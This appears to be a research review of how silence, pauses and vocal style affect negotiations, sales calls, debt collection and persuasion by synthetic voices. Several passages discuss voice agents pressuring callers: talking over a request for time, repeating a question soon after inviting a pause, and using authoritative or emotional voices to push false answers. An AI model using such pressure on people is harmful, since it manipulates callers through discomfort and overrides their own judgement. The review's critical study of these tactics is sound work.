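*Silence is golden* (Curhan, Overbeck and colleagues, 2022) compared two theories of how silence affects a negotiation. One is that silence intimidates the other side, so the silent party should claim more value. The other is that it gives the silent party time to reflect, so the two sides should create more value between them. Across four studies, pairs of people negotiated over a job, one as candidate and one as recruiter.

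In the first study, participants received no instructions about silence. A computer picked out every silence of at least three seconds. Pairs with more of these silences created more value, and breakthroughs were more likely just after a silence than at other times. HuffPost gives the useful range as three to nine seconds. Curhan told HuffPost that he suspected, but could not prove, that longer silences become awkward. The direction of cause is uncertain, since a pair who have just noticed a possible trade may go quiet to work it out.

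In the second study, the researchers addressed that problem by privately telling one or both negotiators to use long silences. This led pairs to create more value, but silence may not be the only reason, because someone who has to remember to stop talking may also pay closer attention to the whole exchange.

The third study tested whether silence works by making people more reflective. Negotiators who used silence showed more of what the researchers call a deliberative mindset, but they reported this themselves after the negotiation, according to MIT Sloan's *Silence is golden* (2021), a press release about the research. These self-reports are weaker evidence than the agreements, because people who have just negotiated well may remember having been thoughtful even if they weren't.

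This study also made the difference in status more obvious by making the candidate a freelance consultant just out of school and the recruiter a chief operating officer. The pair created more value when the chief operating officer used silence, but not when the consultant did. Walsh's *In negotiation, use silence to improve outcomes for all* reports that the consultants who had to fall silent also felt worse about the process. Curhan's explanation is that they were too preoccupied with the tension to use the time for thinking. HuffPost suggests that junior people may also worry about breaking the rule that they should answer a superior promptly.

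In the fourth study, some negotiators were told to use silence and others to solve problems. Silence led to more value creation and weakened people's belief in a "fixed pie", the assumption that whatever one side gains the other must lose. A recruiter who thinks this way would assume that the candidate cares as much about vacation as she does, and would never suggest the trade in the table. It is slightly surprising that the instruction to use silence worked better. Perhaps an instruction to solve problems gives people a goal but no obvious way to reach it, whereas pausing for three seconds is easy.

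The researchers found no link between long silences and the share of value that the silent party claimed, and the other side did not feel worse about the negotiation. Curhan told Walsh that the team had expected silence to make the experience "weird or unpleasant" for the other side. This seems at odds with the evidence that long gaps are awkward between strangers, but a pause may seem natural when a negotiator has to think about a complicated offer.

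### Fast talkers and better deals

*Zooming Out on Bargaining Tables* (Di Stasi, Templeton and Quoidbach, 2023) analysed 38,564 turns from 239 recorded online negotiations between 380 people. Negotiators who talked more, talked faster and paused less tended to get better deals, the reverse of what one might expect if long silences help negotiators. Those who refrained from interrupting and varied the length of their turns were better liked.

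The negotiators were MBA students talking over Zoom. *The conversation dynamics that can make or break a deal*, an article from Esade, the business school where two of the researchers worked, describes the exercises. In one, the students played a newspaper's executive editor and its advertising manager deciding how to spend a million dollars. In the other, they played a recruiter and a successful job candidate agreeing on terms. Each pair filled in a contract together, then each student privately recorded how they felt about the process and the other negotiator.

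Speaking time was the strongest predictor of a good deal, though a modest one. The average negotiator talked for about 46 per cent of the conversation. Someone who talked for 55 per cent would be expected to score higher by about an eighth of the typical spread in scores. The relationships with speed and pauses were about as strong. Together, all 16 measures of timing accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation in gains. With so many measures, one or two might look important by chance, but the main results held in most of the researchers' checks, which included controlling for the negotiator's role and the length of the conversation.

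The bigger problem is that the students were not told how to talk, so their way of talking may not explain the deals they got. As Esade points out, negotiators who talk more may simply be better prepared. A student who has studied the case will have more to say, say it faster and hesitate less, and would probably get a good deal however they spoke. The article suggests that live feedback could help negotiators adjust their timing. That might work, but the recordings cannot show that a badly prepared negotiator would gain anything by talking faster.

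Reply speed predicted neither the deal nor how much people liked each other, but this is only weak evidence that it has no effect. The typical gap before a reply was 1.4 seconds, about seven times as long as in ordinary conversation. The two people in each pair also had nearly identical reply speeds, so this measure could hardly show which of them gained by answering sooner.

Interruptions made up about 3 per cent of turns. Human coders identified them in about half of the recordings, and a program trained on their decisions did so in the rest. People who interrupted more got no better deals and were liked less, which fits Farley's finding on liking. If they also gained status, it did not earn them more points. The link between interrupting and being liked less appeared mostly in long negotiations, which people enjoyed less anyway, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers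 controlled for length.

### The first five minutes

Curhan and Pentland used the job exercise with the bonus and the vacation to study how well the start of a negotiation predicts its result. They recruited 112 MBA students and kept 50 pairs for the analysis. In each pair, one student played a vice president and the other a middle manager who wanted a transfer. They sat face to face, and a computer analysed the sound of the first five minutes but not the words. It measured how much of the time each person talked, how far each influenced the other's turn-taking, how much their pitch and volume varied, and how often they exchanged very short utterances such as "OK?" and "OK!", which Curhan and Pentland called mirroring.

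These features accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in individual scores and none of the variation in the joint total. The 30 per cent figure measures how closely a statistical model fitted the same 50 pairs the researchers had used to build it. They did not test the model on new pairs, and with this many features it would almost certainly do worse on them.

The same behavior often helped one side but not the other. Vice presidents who talked more got better results, but when middle managers talked more, the vice president benefited instead. Mirroring went with higher scores for managers but made no difference to vice presidents. Curhan and Pentland suggest that it may be less acceptable for a junior person to talk a great deal. They concede that they never checked whether the students felt any difference in status, and that the two roles also differed in their points.

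Variation in pitch and volume was the only feature that worked the same way for both roles. Negotiators who varied them more got worse deals, and their counterparts got better ones. Yet in Van Zant and Berger's experiments, more variation in volume had made a sales pitch more persuasive. A lively voice may show enthusiasm, which helps when recommending a television, but in a negotiation it may show how badly the speaker wants the deal. Curhan and Pentland predicted their result for roughly these reasons, but neither team compared the two situations directly.

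An earlier draft suggests how fragile the smaller findings are. The 2005 draft of *Thin slices of negotiation*, by Curhan, Pentland and colleagues, analysed 46 pairs with a different statistical method and reported that mirroring by the vice president went with a higher joint total. That result disappeared in the published paper, which analysed 50 pairs. The harm from a varied voice appeared in both versions, at least for managers, so that finding deserves more trust.

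### How both findings could be true

Silence improved deals in Curhan's experiments, but in the Zoom recordings people who paused less got better deals. The most likely explanation is that the two teams measured different kinds of silence. Curhan and colleagues counted only silences of three seconds or more. In the Zoom recordings, a break of just 180 milliseconds inside a person's turn counted as a pause, so the measure mostly captured small hesitations. A fluent speaker may rarely hesitate but still stop for five seconds to consider a trade.

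Curhan measured joint gains and Di Stasi and colleagues measured individual ones, but this explains less of the difference between their results than it seems to. If silence enlarges the total without changing each side's share, the silent negotiator's own score should rise too, just as half of 8,000 is more than half of 5,600. A study of individual scores should therefore also find that long silences help.

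The distinction between claiming and creating value helps explain why talkative people did well. Negotiators tended to get a worse deal when the other side talked more and a better one when the other side paused more. Fluent negotiators may therefore have been winning a larger share of the points without increasing the total.

Instructions alone cannot explain the conflict, because the silences in Curhan's first study arose naturally and were associated with results in the same direction as the silences that the researchers later asked for. But someone who hesitates because they have lost the thread is probably in a different state of mind from someone who has decided to stop and think.

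Status does not seem to explain the conflict either, because the Zoom results changed little when the researchers took account of who played which role. But status may limit how widely either finding applies, since silence did not help consultants facing a chief operating officer, and talking more did not help middle managers facing a vice president. People with less power seem to have fewer ways to use timing to their advantage, though this rests on two studies with students in assigned roles.

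Video lag could have lengthened the gaps before replies and made people talk over each other by accident. This lag may be one reason reply speed predicted nothing in the Zoom recordings. It explains the result on pauses less well, because a speaker's mid-sentence hesitations do not depend on how quickly the other person's voice reaches her.

### Does silence extract concessions?

Negotiators often hear that they should make an offer and then say nothing, because the other side will give something away to end the silence. Karrass (2009), a firm that trains negotiators, illustrates this with an invented scene. Roy is silently thinking about food, but Pat assumes she has offended him, so she halves her demand and hands back an earlier concession.

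Someone who makes an offer and hears nothing plausibly has a reason to improve it before the answer comes. *Expanded transition spaces* cites the conversation analyst Judy Davidson, who noted that silence after an offer can come from puzzlement or from doubt about whether the offer is acceptable, and that it can be the first sign of a rejection.

*Characteristics of silence among Chinese people in intercultural communication* describes leaders and senior figures who pause for five to seven seconds to assert dominance and command respect. In one negotiation, such a pause made the statement after it seem more considered and authoritative. These observations of speakers do not measure what anyone conceded.

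When Curhan, Jennifer Overbeck and their co-authors measured concessions, the advice failed, and silent negotiators did not take a larger share. They could still end up with more points, but they did so by finding better trades, which also benefited the other side. This contradicts the usual intuition, which Overbeck describes in Melbourne Business School's *Why you shouldn't be afraid of silence during a negotiation*, that the other person will "get freaked out" and give away value.

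This is good evidence against the broad claim that silence wins concessions, but weaker evidence against the specific tactic. Curhan told Walsh that the team had not looked at what people said or did before they went silent, so silence straight after an offer might work differently from silence at another point. The pairs also had many terms to trade. In a negotiation over a single price, there is no larger total to find, so silence could only shift the price. Judging by its title, an earlier conference paper by three members of the team reached a different conclusion. *The Benefits of Silence in Negotiation* (Cho, Zhang and Overbeck, 2015) said that brief silences help with both claiming and creating value. The later and larger set of studies should probably count for more.

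The effect may also depend on who is silent. In their project outline *Silence Helps Men but Hurts Women*, Ren and Schweitzer planned to test replies to an offer directly, using a negotiation bot. They predicted that men who responded to an offer with silence would seem more powerful and get a better outcome, and that women would get a worse one. The title describes this prediction, not a finding.

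Silence can even work against the person who uses it. Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich (2025), in *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information*, found that bargainers on eBay took hours longer to accept bad offers and to reject good ones, so a perceptive counterpart could learn something from the delay.

### Time to think and pressure to speak

When a voice agent stays silent for five seconds, it can give a listener time to think or pressure her to speak just to end the silence. The difference matters to whether the agent is manipulating her, because time to think helps her use her judgement, while pressure works through discomfort that has nothing to do with whether an offer is good.

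Curhan's studies are the best evidence that silence can help people think, but there is also some from medicine and therapy. Templeton and colleagues cite research in which therapists described using silence on purpose to encourage reflection, and other research in which long gaps helped patients feel that their doctor had heard and understood them. *How Speakers Orient to the Notable Absence of Talk* describes a therapy session in which a patient has realised that her parents' traits need not pass to the next generation, and speaks of "letting go". Later in the session there is a remarkably long silence. When the therapist comments on it, the patient says she has had a peaceful feeling.

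In Curhan's experiments, though, the person who chose to be silent did the extra reflecting, and nobody showed that the other person thought any harder. A developer therefore could not expect the same benefit from adding three-second silences to an agent's speech, since the caller would not have chosen them and might only wonder whether the line was dead. An agent that lets the caller pause to think is the closer equivalent. Older pipelines with a silence detector would interrupt every silence that Curhan found useful.

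The evidence that silence puts pressure on people is mainly about how they feel. Strangers find long gaps awkward, and one four-second silence can leave people feeling rejected. Some of them would presumably say yes to make the feeling stop, but none of these experiments showed this. Curhan's negotiators were also in a better position than many callers because they knew the terms, had their own goals and could make a counter-offer. A customer who has just heard a price for the first time might find silence harder to resist.

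Whether a silence gives time or applies pressure depends partly on what comes before it. Suppose the agent in the internet provider's call says, "Take as long as you like, and tell me when you've decided." The woman can then be quiet for ten seconds without awkwardness. If it asks, "So shall I renew it?", she is expected to fill the same ten seconds. Similarly, Curhan speculated to Walsh that asking for a moment to think before going quiet for 15 seconds would bother the other side less than going quiet without a word. A doctoral thesis by Tina Dudenhoffer at the University of Amsterdam gives this some support, since she found that announcing one's behaviour during an interaction can make a person seem more transparent and improve rapport.

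An agent might exploit that as well, by inviting the caller to take her time and then repeating the question after two seconds. She would feel that she was keeping it waiting, even though it had told her there was no hurry.

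## Evidence from real sales, survey and collection calls

In most of the studies discussed so far, little depended on what people decided. In real calls and pitches, people gave up time or money, or refused to. As with the recorded negotiations, though, it is hard to separate the effect of delivery from the effects of everything else the speakers did.

### Telephone survey invitations

Survey interviewers are convenient to study because they all ask for much the same thing. In *Interviewer speech and the success of survey invitations*, Conrad, Broome and colleagues (2013) analysed 1,380 recorded calls in which 100 interviewers invited people to take part in five University of Michigan surveys. Each call ended with the householder agreeing, refusing or arranging a call-back.

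Interviewers did best when they used a few fillers, such as "um" and "uh". Householders agreed to take part in about 3 per cent of calls with no fillers, 36 per cent of calls with up to 1.28 fillers per 100 words, and 12 per cent of calls with the most fillers. Conrad and colleagues suggest that a perfectly fluent interviewer sounds as if she is reading a script, while one who hesitates a little seems to be composing the invitation for the person she has called. They propose that automated interviewers might also do better with moderately disfluent speech.

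But call length could explain much of this pattern. Someone who refuses at once leaves the interviewer little time to say "um". An interviewer who averages two fillers per 100 words would use none in about six in ten 25-word calls, and a single filler in a call that short would put it in the group with the highest rate. A call needs at least 78 words to have a rate above zero but no higher than 1.28 per 100 words, and many unwilling people will have hung up by then. Short, unsuccessful calls would therefore tend to have either no fillers or a high rate of them, even if fillers influenced nobody. The statistical models controlled for the survey and for the interviewer's experience and accent, but not for call length.

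Benkí, Broome and colleagues (2011), in *Effects of speech rate, pitch, and pausing on survey participation decisions*, studied other features of the same recordings. Agreement was highest when interviewers spoke at 3.5 words a second, and when they paused at least once but no more than about every other turn. Short calls may be a problem for the finding on pauses too. Both male and female interviewers had a lower pitch in successful calls than in refusals, which fits Guyer's laboratory results. More variation in pitch was associated with success for female interviewers and failure for male ones. Earlier research on interviewers' pitch had produced contradictory results, and some studies had only six interviewers.

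The recordings also show how the two people took turns:

| Outcome of the call | Householder's backchannels | Both talking at once | Interviewer interrupting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 14% | 12% | 10.4% |
| Arranged a call-back | 9% | 17% | 14.2% |
| Refused | 4% | 24% | 12.6% |

The researchers divided each call into short units. The first two columns of figures are shares of those units, and the last is a share of the householder's turns. Backchannels seem to follow a person's decision, since they became more frequent after householders said they were willing to take part and less frequent after they said they weren't interested. Conrad and colleagues wonder whether an interviewer could reverse the process by pausing longer to draw out an "uh huh" that makes the householder feel more engaged. Nobody had tested this, but a voice agent could easily try it on many people.

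Interviewers interrupted most in calls that ended with a call-back. In one call, a woman suggests that the researchers try somebody else and take her off the list. The interviewer talks over her, explains that a scientific study can't drop a number, and asks when would be a better time. She suggests Monday. Conrad and colleagues think interviewers interrupted strategically, to head off a refusal. The voice agent in the internet provider's call similarly talked over the woman's request for time.

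But the interruptions may not have produced the call-backs. Interviewers often broke in when householders said they had no time, and mostly responded by looking for a more convenient time, which addressed the objection. They might have got just as many call-backs by letting the person finish. The difference between call-backs and refusals is also small, at less than two percentage points.

### Crowdfunding pitches

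On Kickstarter, people pledge money to projects after watching a video pitch, and a project receives nothing unless it reaches its target. In *Audio Mining*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2021) used commercial voice-analysis software to score how focused, stressed and emotionally extreme each speaker sounded in the videos for 6,755 music projects and 3,966 technology projects.

About 57 per cent of the music projects succeeded. The estimated chance of success was about 10 percentage points higher for the most focused voices than for the least, 8 points higher for the least stressed than for the most, and 14 points higher for the least emotionally extreme than for the most. These figures compare voices near the two ends of each scale, so the difference between two typical speakers would be smaller. Focus and emotion also predicted success among technology projects, but stress did not.

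Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the software's scores are something of a black box, though they checked their results with a different program. They controlled for the funding target, the speaker's number of Facebook friends, the brightness of the video, and the length and sentiment of the written description, but the speakers still said different things in their videos. For example, a musician who has planned her album carefully may sound focused because she has something definite to say.

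To isolate tone, the researchers had a woman record the same script pitching a picnic cooler in four tones: neutral, stressed, overexcited and focused. Each of 413 online participants heard one version, and tone accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in how willing they were to fund the product. This makes it more plausible that tone also affected the Kickstarter results, although participants in the experiment did not have to pay.

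### Skill, customers and wording

A company's best sellers may pause more than their colleagues, but the pauses may not be why they sell more. Similarly, the fluent negotiators on Zoom may simply have been better prepared. Managers may also give the best sellers the most promising customers. In surveys, assignments can instead make a persuasive voice look less effective than it is. Conrad and colleagues note that survey managers often send their more successful interviewers to households that have repeatedly resisted taking part.

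The effect of wording is just as hard to separate from that of delivery. Conrad and colleagues admit they can't tell whether householders responded to the fillers or to an invitation that the interviewer had adapted to them. *The persuasive impact of text and audio features on technology crowdfunding campaigns* reports that text and voice features influence funding more in combination than separately. The two may reinforce each other, but people who prepare a good script probably also rehearse it.

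The listener also affects the speaker. A seller who hears a customer warming to an offer may relax and slow down, so her delivery reflects a decision the customer has nearly made. Collecting more recordings doesn't solve any of these problems. Assigning customers to sellers at random would prevent bias in which customers each seller gets, but the sellers would still differ in skill and wording.

### Making the buyer wait

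Desai and Jindal (2024) avoided most of these difficulties in *Getting a Break in Bargaining* by running experiments in which people could buy everyday products such as mugs, tumblers and USB drives. They studied what happens when a seller unexpectedly makes the buyer wait, as car dealers do when they leave to "talk to the manager". *When Waiting Pays*, a Fuqua School of Business article about the research, describes three studies, some with students in person and others online with more than 400 American adults. In some conditions the seller interrupted the bargaining, for example to take "an important phone call".

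In one experiment, 64 per cent of people bought at a fixed price and 87 per cent bought after bargaining with an unexpected delay. The delay seems to have mattered, because bargaining without one gave much the same results as a fixed price. A 90-second delay sometimes raised the final price as well.

Desai suggests that buyers who have waited longer than they planned may conclude that they must really want the product, or may continue because they have already spent the time. Neither explanation depends on the quality of the mug being sold. Some buyers, however, said they appreciated the time to think. If that fully explained the effect, the delay should also have helped when buyers knew about it in advance, but it didn't. This isn't conclusive, because buyers who expect a slow negotiation may avoid it, but a tactic that works only when people don't expect it is plausibly manipulative.

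Delays in a real market had the opposite effect on sales. *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining* (Fong and Waisman, 2025) used records of millions of eBay negotiations, in which sellers took an average of 5.4 hours to make a counter-offer. Slow sellers may differ from quick ones in other ways, so the researchers used each seller's delay in an earlier, unrelated negotiation to help isolate the effect of waiting. Doubling the delay reduced the chance of a sale by 1.3 percentage points and raised the final price relative to the buyer's first offer by 74 cents.

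An eBay buyer who waits five hours for a written reply can look at other listings or lose interest. Fong and Waisman also suggest that buyers take a long delay as a sign that the seller is in no hurry to compromise. Someone who waits 90 seconds in the middle of a negotiation has less chance to shop around, and so, probably, does a telephone caller on hold. Both delays are far longer than the gaps and pauses of ordinary conversation, so neither study shows what an extra second of silence would do.

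### A telesales agent built from recordings

Companies can now try to copy their best salespeople. In *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales*, Kaewtawee, Modecrua and colleagues (2025) sampled about 1,000 calls, picked out the strongest and turned them into a long set of instructions for an existing voice model. The instructions covered product facts, common objections, ways of closing a sale and a "warm, friendly yet professional" manner. The method copied mainly what good salespeople say, and the model supplied its own voice and timing.

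To test the agent, the researchers had someone play three customers (one cooperative, one sceptical about the price and one annoyed) in conversations with both the AI and a human seller. Seven experienced evaluators scored the recordings on 22 criteria without knowing which seller was the AI. The AI did as well as the human seller at introducing itself and explaining the product, but worse at handling objections and pushing towards a sale, especially with the difficult customers.

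One reason was that the agent gave up its turn too often, because its instructions stressed politeness so heavily. Human sellers sometimes redirected a customer who rambled. Kaewtawee and colleagues softened the politeness instruction and added examples of steering a conversation back. They also stated the goal of the call more clearly, cut repetitive rules and gave the model extra training on product questions and objections. Its scores for objections and sales drive then rose by roughly 20 per cent, but with so many changes at once, it is unclear how much the firmer turn-taking contributed. The evaluators were also judging a few staged calls against a company's idea of good selling, and a customer might have scored the same behaviour quite differently.

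### Human and AI debt collectors

Collecting real debts is a much harder test. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese consumer-finance company that used both human and AI callers to chase late payments. Their data covered more than 22 million cases, some of which the company had assigned at random. Among these, half the borrowers heard only from people, while the other half heard from the AI on the second to fifth days after the payment was due and from people after that.

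By the fifth day, human callers had collected roughly half of the overdue money, and the AI had collected 12 percentage points less. The gap shrank to 2 points by the tenth day, once people had taken over the AI's cases, and was still 0.7 points a year later. Borrowers who had first heard from the AI were also one to two points more likely to miss each of their next 12 monthly payments.

The company also left debts below 300 yuan (about $42) with the AI for much longer. Choi and colleagues compared debts just below this cut-off with debts just above it, which went to human callers within six days. The AI's shortfall reached 9 points after about a month and was still around 5 points after a year.

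Random assignment rules out the possibility that the AI had worse customers. But the AI and human callers differed in many ways besides delivery, so the comparison doesn't show that the AI's delivery was at fault. The AI followed set scripts, sorted borrowers' replies into seven categories and ended the call if a reply fitted none of them. The human callers could improvise, had a financial incentive to collect and made 29 per cent more calls on the first day. The AI's voice was also easy to recognise as a machine's.

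Comparing only the first call that each borrower answered removes the difference in the number of calls. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI in the first ten seconds, but its calls were about half a minute shorter on average and 21 percentage points less likely to end in a promise to pay. Part of that gap comes from record-keeping, since human callers could count a promise to pay the next day and the AI could not. But borrowers called by the AI were also 18 percentage points less likely to pay on the day of the call, and those who made a promise to it were less likely to keep it.

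Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine feels less binding. They found that borrowers whose first call came from an inexperienced human, or came at a weekend, also paid less at first but soon caught up, which may mean that contact with an AI does some particular harm. But even the weaker human callers collected much more than the AI did, so an equally ineffective person might have done the same harm.

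Timing may have played a part as well. The AI met a long silence in 22 per cent of its calls and responded by ending the conversation. A human collector could have waited, or asked whether the borrower was still there. A human collector's voice may also matter. Choi and colleagues cite research by Laudenbach and Siegel in which bank agents with more likeable voices were especially effective at getting late borrowers to pay.

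These AI callers date from 2021 and 2022, so they are a poor guide to what current voice models could do. Even older AI callers did well with an easier request. In a 2019 experiment that Choi and colleagues describe, they matched proficient human sellers when offering attractive loan renewals, at least when they didn't begin by saying they were machines.

### Field results from 2026

Newer voice agents have done well in recruitment. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that applicants interviewed by an AI agent were 12 per cent more likely to receive a job offer than those interviewed by a person. More of them also started the job and stayed in it. The firm randomised 67,056 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), and human recruiters still decided whom to hire.

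The AI's advantage seems to have come from gathering better information. Jabarian and Henkel analysed transcripts and found that the AI's interviews were more consistent but still adapted to the applicant. Transcripts leave out most of the delivery, so it is unknown how much delivery contributed. The applicants already wanted the job, so the AI had much less persuading to do than a debt collector or a salesman.

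Sales would be a closer test, but one of the main field trials of 2026, *Selling in the Wild*, was conducted by text chat rather than speech. It compared an AI sales agent with 59 human sales associates on the same websites.

### Approving the words but not the voice

Some developers prevent a voice agent from saying anything improper by giving it a fixed list of sentences. Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn (2026), in *Following the Flow the Law Requires*, built a debt-collection agent of this kind for Thailand, where a collector may not reveal a debt to the wrong person or make threats. It is a cascaded system, but its text model can only choose from a catalogue of sentences that the creditor has approved. A typical catalogue had 57 entries. Software fills in details such as the amount owed.

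The main difficulty is choosing the right sentence at the right time. After training on 2,506 conversations that followed many procedures, the model passed 40 of 43 test scenarios, up from 15 before training. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues say that compliance reviewers only need to check a finite set of sentences, because the agent cannot say anything else.

They describe a review of text. A sentence such as "You told us you would pay on Friday" can be a reminder or an accusation depending on which words are stressed, and a reviewer who only reads it can't tell which the borrower will hear. A long silence after "Can you pay today?" wouldn't appear in the catalogue.

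Extending the approval to prosody would be fairly easy, because someone could listen to the synthesiser read all 57 sentences, though names and amounts would still vary between calls. Timing would be harder to approve in advance. The system has about one second to prepare each turn and may need to consult the model several times in that second, so the reply gap will vary. A creditor could at least set limits on the gaps and check recordings against them.

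### Scam calls

Fraudsters have no reason to seek approval for their words or delivery. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, tested whether people can recognise a synthetic voice on a scam call. They played 22 people 16 short clips, eight with AI voices and eight with human voices reading the same scripts. The listeners were right only 37.5 per cent of the time. Most of them took six of the AI clips for human and five of the human clips for AI.

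When listeners explained their answers, they often mentioned pauses, fillers, cadence, variation in the voice and how much emotion it conveyed. Bhatti and colleagues conclude that people could not tell the two kinds of voice apart. But the listeners scored below the 50 per cent or so expected from guessing, so these cues may have misled them. They were often moderately or highly confident when they were wrong.

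The exact score means little because it depends on two synthetic voices and two human speakers. People may also sound less natural reading a script aloud than talking, which would help explain why listeners mistook so many of them for machines. Still, listeners named much the same cues that Conrad and colleagues thought made an interviewer sound spontaneous, and the AI clips often contained those cues too.

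The listeners only classified the clips, so the study doesn't show whether a human-sounding voice makes a scam more successful. The debt-collection results give some reason to think it might. If borrowers felt less bound by their promises because they knew they were talking to a machine, an AI caller they took for a person would not have that disadvantage.

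## Experiments that change only how a machine speaks

Human speakers are hard to control in an experiment because they tend to change several features of their voice at once, as Van Zant and Berger's readers did, and never speak exactly the same way twice. A speech synthesiser takes the words and the voice settings separately, so researchers can have it read one sentence in several styles and play each version to as many people as they like. In a live conversation, software can delay a finished answer by a set number of seconds, which controls the reply gap more precisely than a human speaker could.

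Researchers can easily test a machine's delivery while keeping its words the same, but some experiments on delivery also changed the wording or let a language model write a new answer for each person. Two of the main experiments on timing used typed chat, where the machine can pause before replying but has no voice.

### Five styles of a Mandarin voice

*The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest effects in this field. The study tested whether the style of a synthetic voice could work as a "dark pattern", a design that tricks or pressures people into doing something they didn't intend. All the voices were female and spoke Mandarin. The 36 participants, who were 22 or 23 years old on average, used a website that imitated voice shopping and a spoken question-answering service. They listened to recordings and responded by clicking,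 so they never held a conversation with the machine.

Zhang and colleagues used five voice styles: authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent and uncertain. Each had a normal and an exaggerated version, and the researchers compared them with a neutral voice like that of a commercial assistant. Participants did three kinds of task in both the shopping and question-answering settings. In the first, they chose between options, one of which the researchers wanted them to pick. In the second, they rated how willing they were to buy a product or how far they trusted a statement. In the third, the voice in the shopping setting tried to talk people out of returning goods or leaving a bad review after a purchase, while in the question-answering setting people judged the credibility of a review. The question-answering tasks used false information.

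In question-answering, the authoritative voice raised the share of choices going to the targeted false answer from 22.7 per cent with the neutral voice to 77.3 per cent. Exaggerating the style made no further difference in that task. In shopping, the share choosing the targeted product rose from 2.9 per cent with the neutral voice to 35.3 per cent with the normal authoritative voice and 61.7 per cent with the exaggerated one.

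The emotional voice did about as well in question-answering, raising the share from 27.2 to 81.8 per cent. The friendly voice raised it from 34.8 to 55.9 per cent.

It is harder to say which features of the voices did this. Zhang and colleagues measured the finished recordings, and the normal versions compare as follows:

| Style | What the researchers intended | Average pitch (Hz) | Speed (sound onsets a second) | Share of silence |
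|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Like a commercial assistant | 248 | 4.6 | 36% |
| Authoritative | Slow and low | 238 | 4.0 | 32% |
| Friendly | Moderate speed, higher pitch | 225 | 3.9 | 35% |
| Emotional | Moderate speed, variable pitch | 323 | 4.0 | 32% |
| Urgent | Fast, slightly high | 246 | 4.4 | 33% |
| Uncertain | Slow, with frequent pauses | 242 | 3.9 | 38% |

The friendly voice was meant to be high but had the lowest pitch. The urgent voice was slower than the neutral one, at least by this rough measure. The authoritative voice was only slightly lower in pitch than the neutral one, so pitch alone is unlikely to explain an effect of more than 50 percentage points. The engine also changed voice quality between styles. The experiment therefore compares whole styles, and a developer could not use it to work out how far to lower a voice's pitch.

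### How 2.9 per cent became "+2027.6%"

Zhang and colleagues summarise the shopping result as an increase of up to 2,027.6 per cent. The figure rose from 2.9 to 61.7 per cent, a gain of 58.8 percentage points, which is about 20.276 times the starting figure. In question-answering, the authoritative voice produced a gain nearly as large, 54.6 points, but the starting figure was 22.7 per cent, so the relative increase was only 240.5 per cent. The two relative increases differ almost entirely because of their starting figures.

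The low starting point may also be based on very few clicks. The three shopping percentages match 1, 12 and 21 choices out of 34. If those were the counts, one more person choosing the target after hearing the neutral voice would have cut the headline increase to about 950 per cent, but would barely have changed the finding that most people chose the target after hearing the exaggerated voice.

The starting point of 2.9 per cent is also surprisingly low. A diagram in the paper suggests that each choice had three options, so someone choosing at random would pick the target about a third of the time. Listeners must have had some reason to avoid that product. This could make the result more impressive, since the voice overcame a real dislike, or it could mean that the products were poorly matched. The starting points in question-answering also ranged from 22.7 to 34.8 per cent, even though the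 comparison voice was always the neutral one.

The contrast between voices may also explain the size of the effect. The description suggests, but doesn't confirm, that the website read only the target in the styled voice and the other options in the neutral one. If so, the target would have stood out simply by sounding different. A shopping assistant would normally read out every option in the same voice.

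The wording was not strictly constant either. Zhang and colleagues say they concentrated on the voice "without directly manipulating the text", but they made small adjustments to the texts to suit each style. This avoids pairing a cheerful sentence with a stern voice, and it also means that an authoritative voice may have been given slightly more authoritative wording. The content also changed between rounds, so the researchers rotated the materials to stop one style from always getting the best product.

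Each participant gave many answers, and answers from the same person tend to be similar. Treating them as coming from different people would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Zhang and colleagues used a mixed linear regression, which can allow for some people being easier to sway than others. They don't say whether their model also allowed for some products and statements being more appealing, which matters because each style was paired with only a few of them. A linear model is also a rough approximation for yes-or-no choices, especially when one of the rates is close to zero.

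The effect on choices remains despite these caveats. A rise of more than 50 points in both settings is too large to blame on small changes of wording, and the emotional voice produced a similar rise. But the exact size is very uncertain, and the percentage increase is best ignored.

### Styles that backfired

The same voices had much smaller effects on ratings, and several of them made people less trusting. These are some of the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7:

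| Setting | What participants rated | Style | Neutral voice | Styled voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Intention to buy | Emotional | 3.12 | 3.76 |
| Shopping | Intention to buy | Urgent | 3.50 | 3.74 |
| Shopping | Intention to buy | Urgent, exaggerated | 3.50 | 3.24 |
| Question-answering | Trust in a false statement | Emotional | 4.97 | 5.20 |
| Question-answering | Trust in a false statement | Friendly | 4.91 | 4.42 |
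| Question-answering | Trust in a false statement | Urgent | 4.78 | 3.85 |
| Question-answering | Credibility of a review | Emotional | 4.41 | 3.47 |
| Question-answering | Credibility of a review | Friendly | 4.27 | 3.73 |

Voice intensity had no significant overall effect on intention to buy, so the changes in the first three rows may be partly due to chance. The drops in question-answering are larger. The paper's conclusion lists urgent tones among those that boost compliance in question-answering, but an urgent voice lowered trust in the false statements by almost a full point.

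Participants said in interviews that a friendly voice seemed too casual for factual information or reminded them of a sales pitch. One said that urgency was motivating at first but made them resist when it became too intense. In these cases the mismatch between voice and subject protected people, because the statements they trusted less were false. A company that tested several voices and kept the most persuasive one would soon remove that protection.

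People's stated preferences poorly predicted which voice would influence them. The authoritative voice did most to change which product they chose, although 20 of the 36 said they favoured passionate, enthusiastic voices for shopping and one asked for a voice that was "not overly authoritative".

Recognising the style did not protect participants either. After the experiment, they could name a voice's style 76 per cent of the time. The authoritative voice was the hardest to identify, but they still got it right two times in three. Zhang and colleagues say that participants who noticed the voice changing thought this was normal in voice shopping or news reading.

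### Tone, age and gender in product recommendations

A larger experiment in English found weaker effects. Pias, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Perceived Tone, Age, and Gender on Voice Assistant Persuasiveness*, asked 335 people online to imagine using a voice assistant to check product reviews. Each person heard one type of synthetic voice read short reviews of six household products, such as hand soap. They rated how likely they were to buy each product after hearing its review, and at the end they rated how compelling and convincing the voice was.

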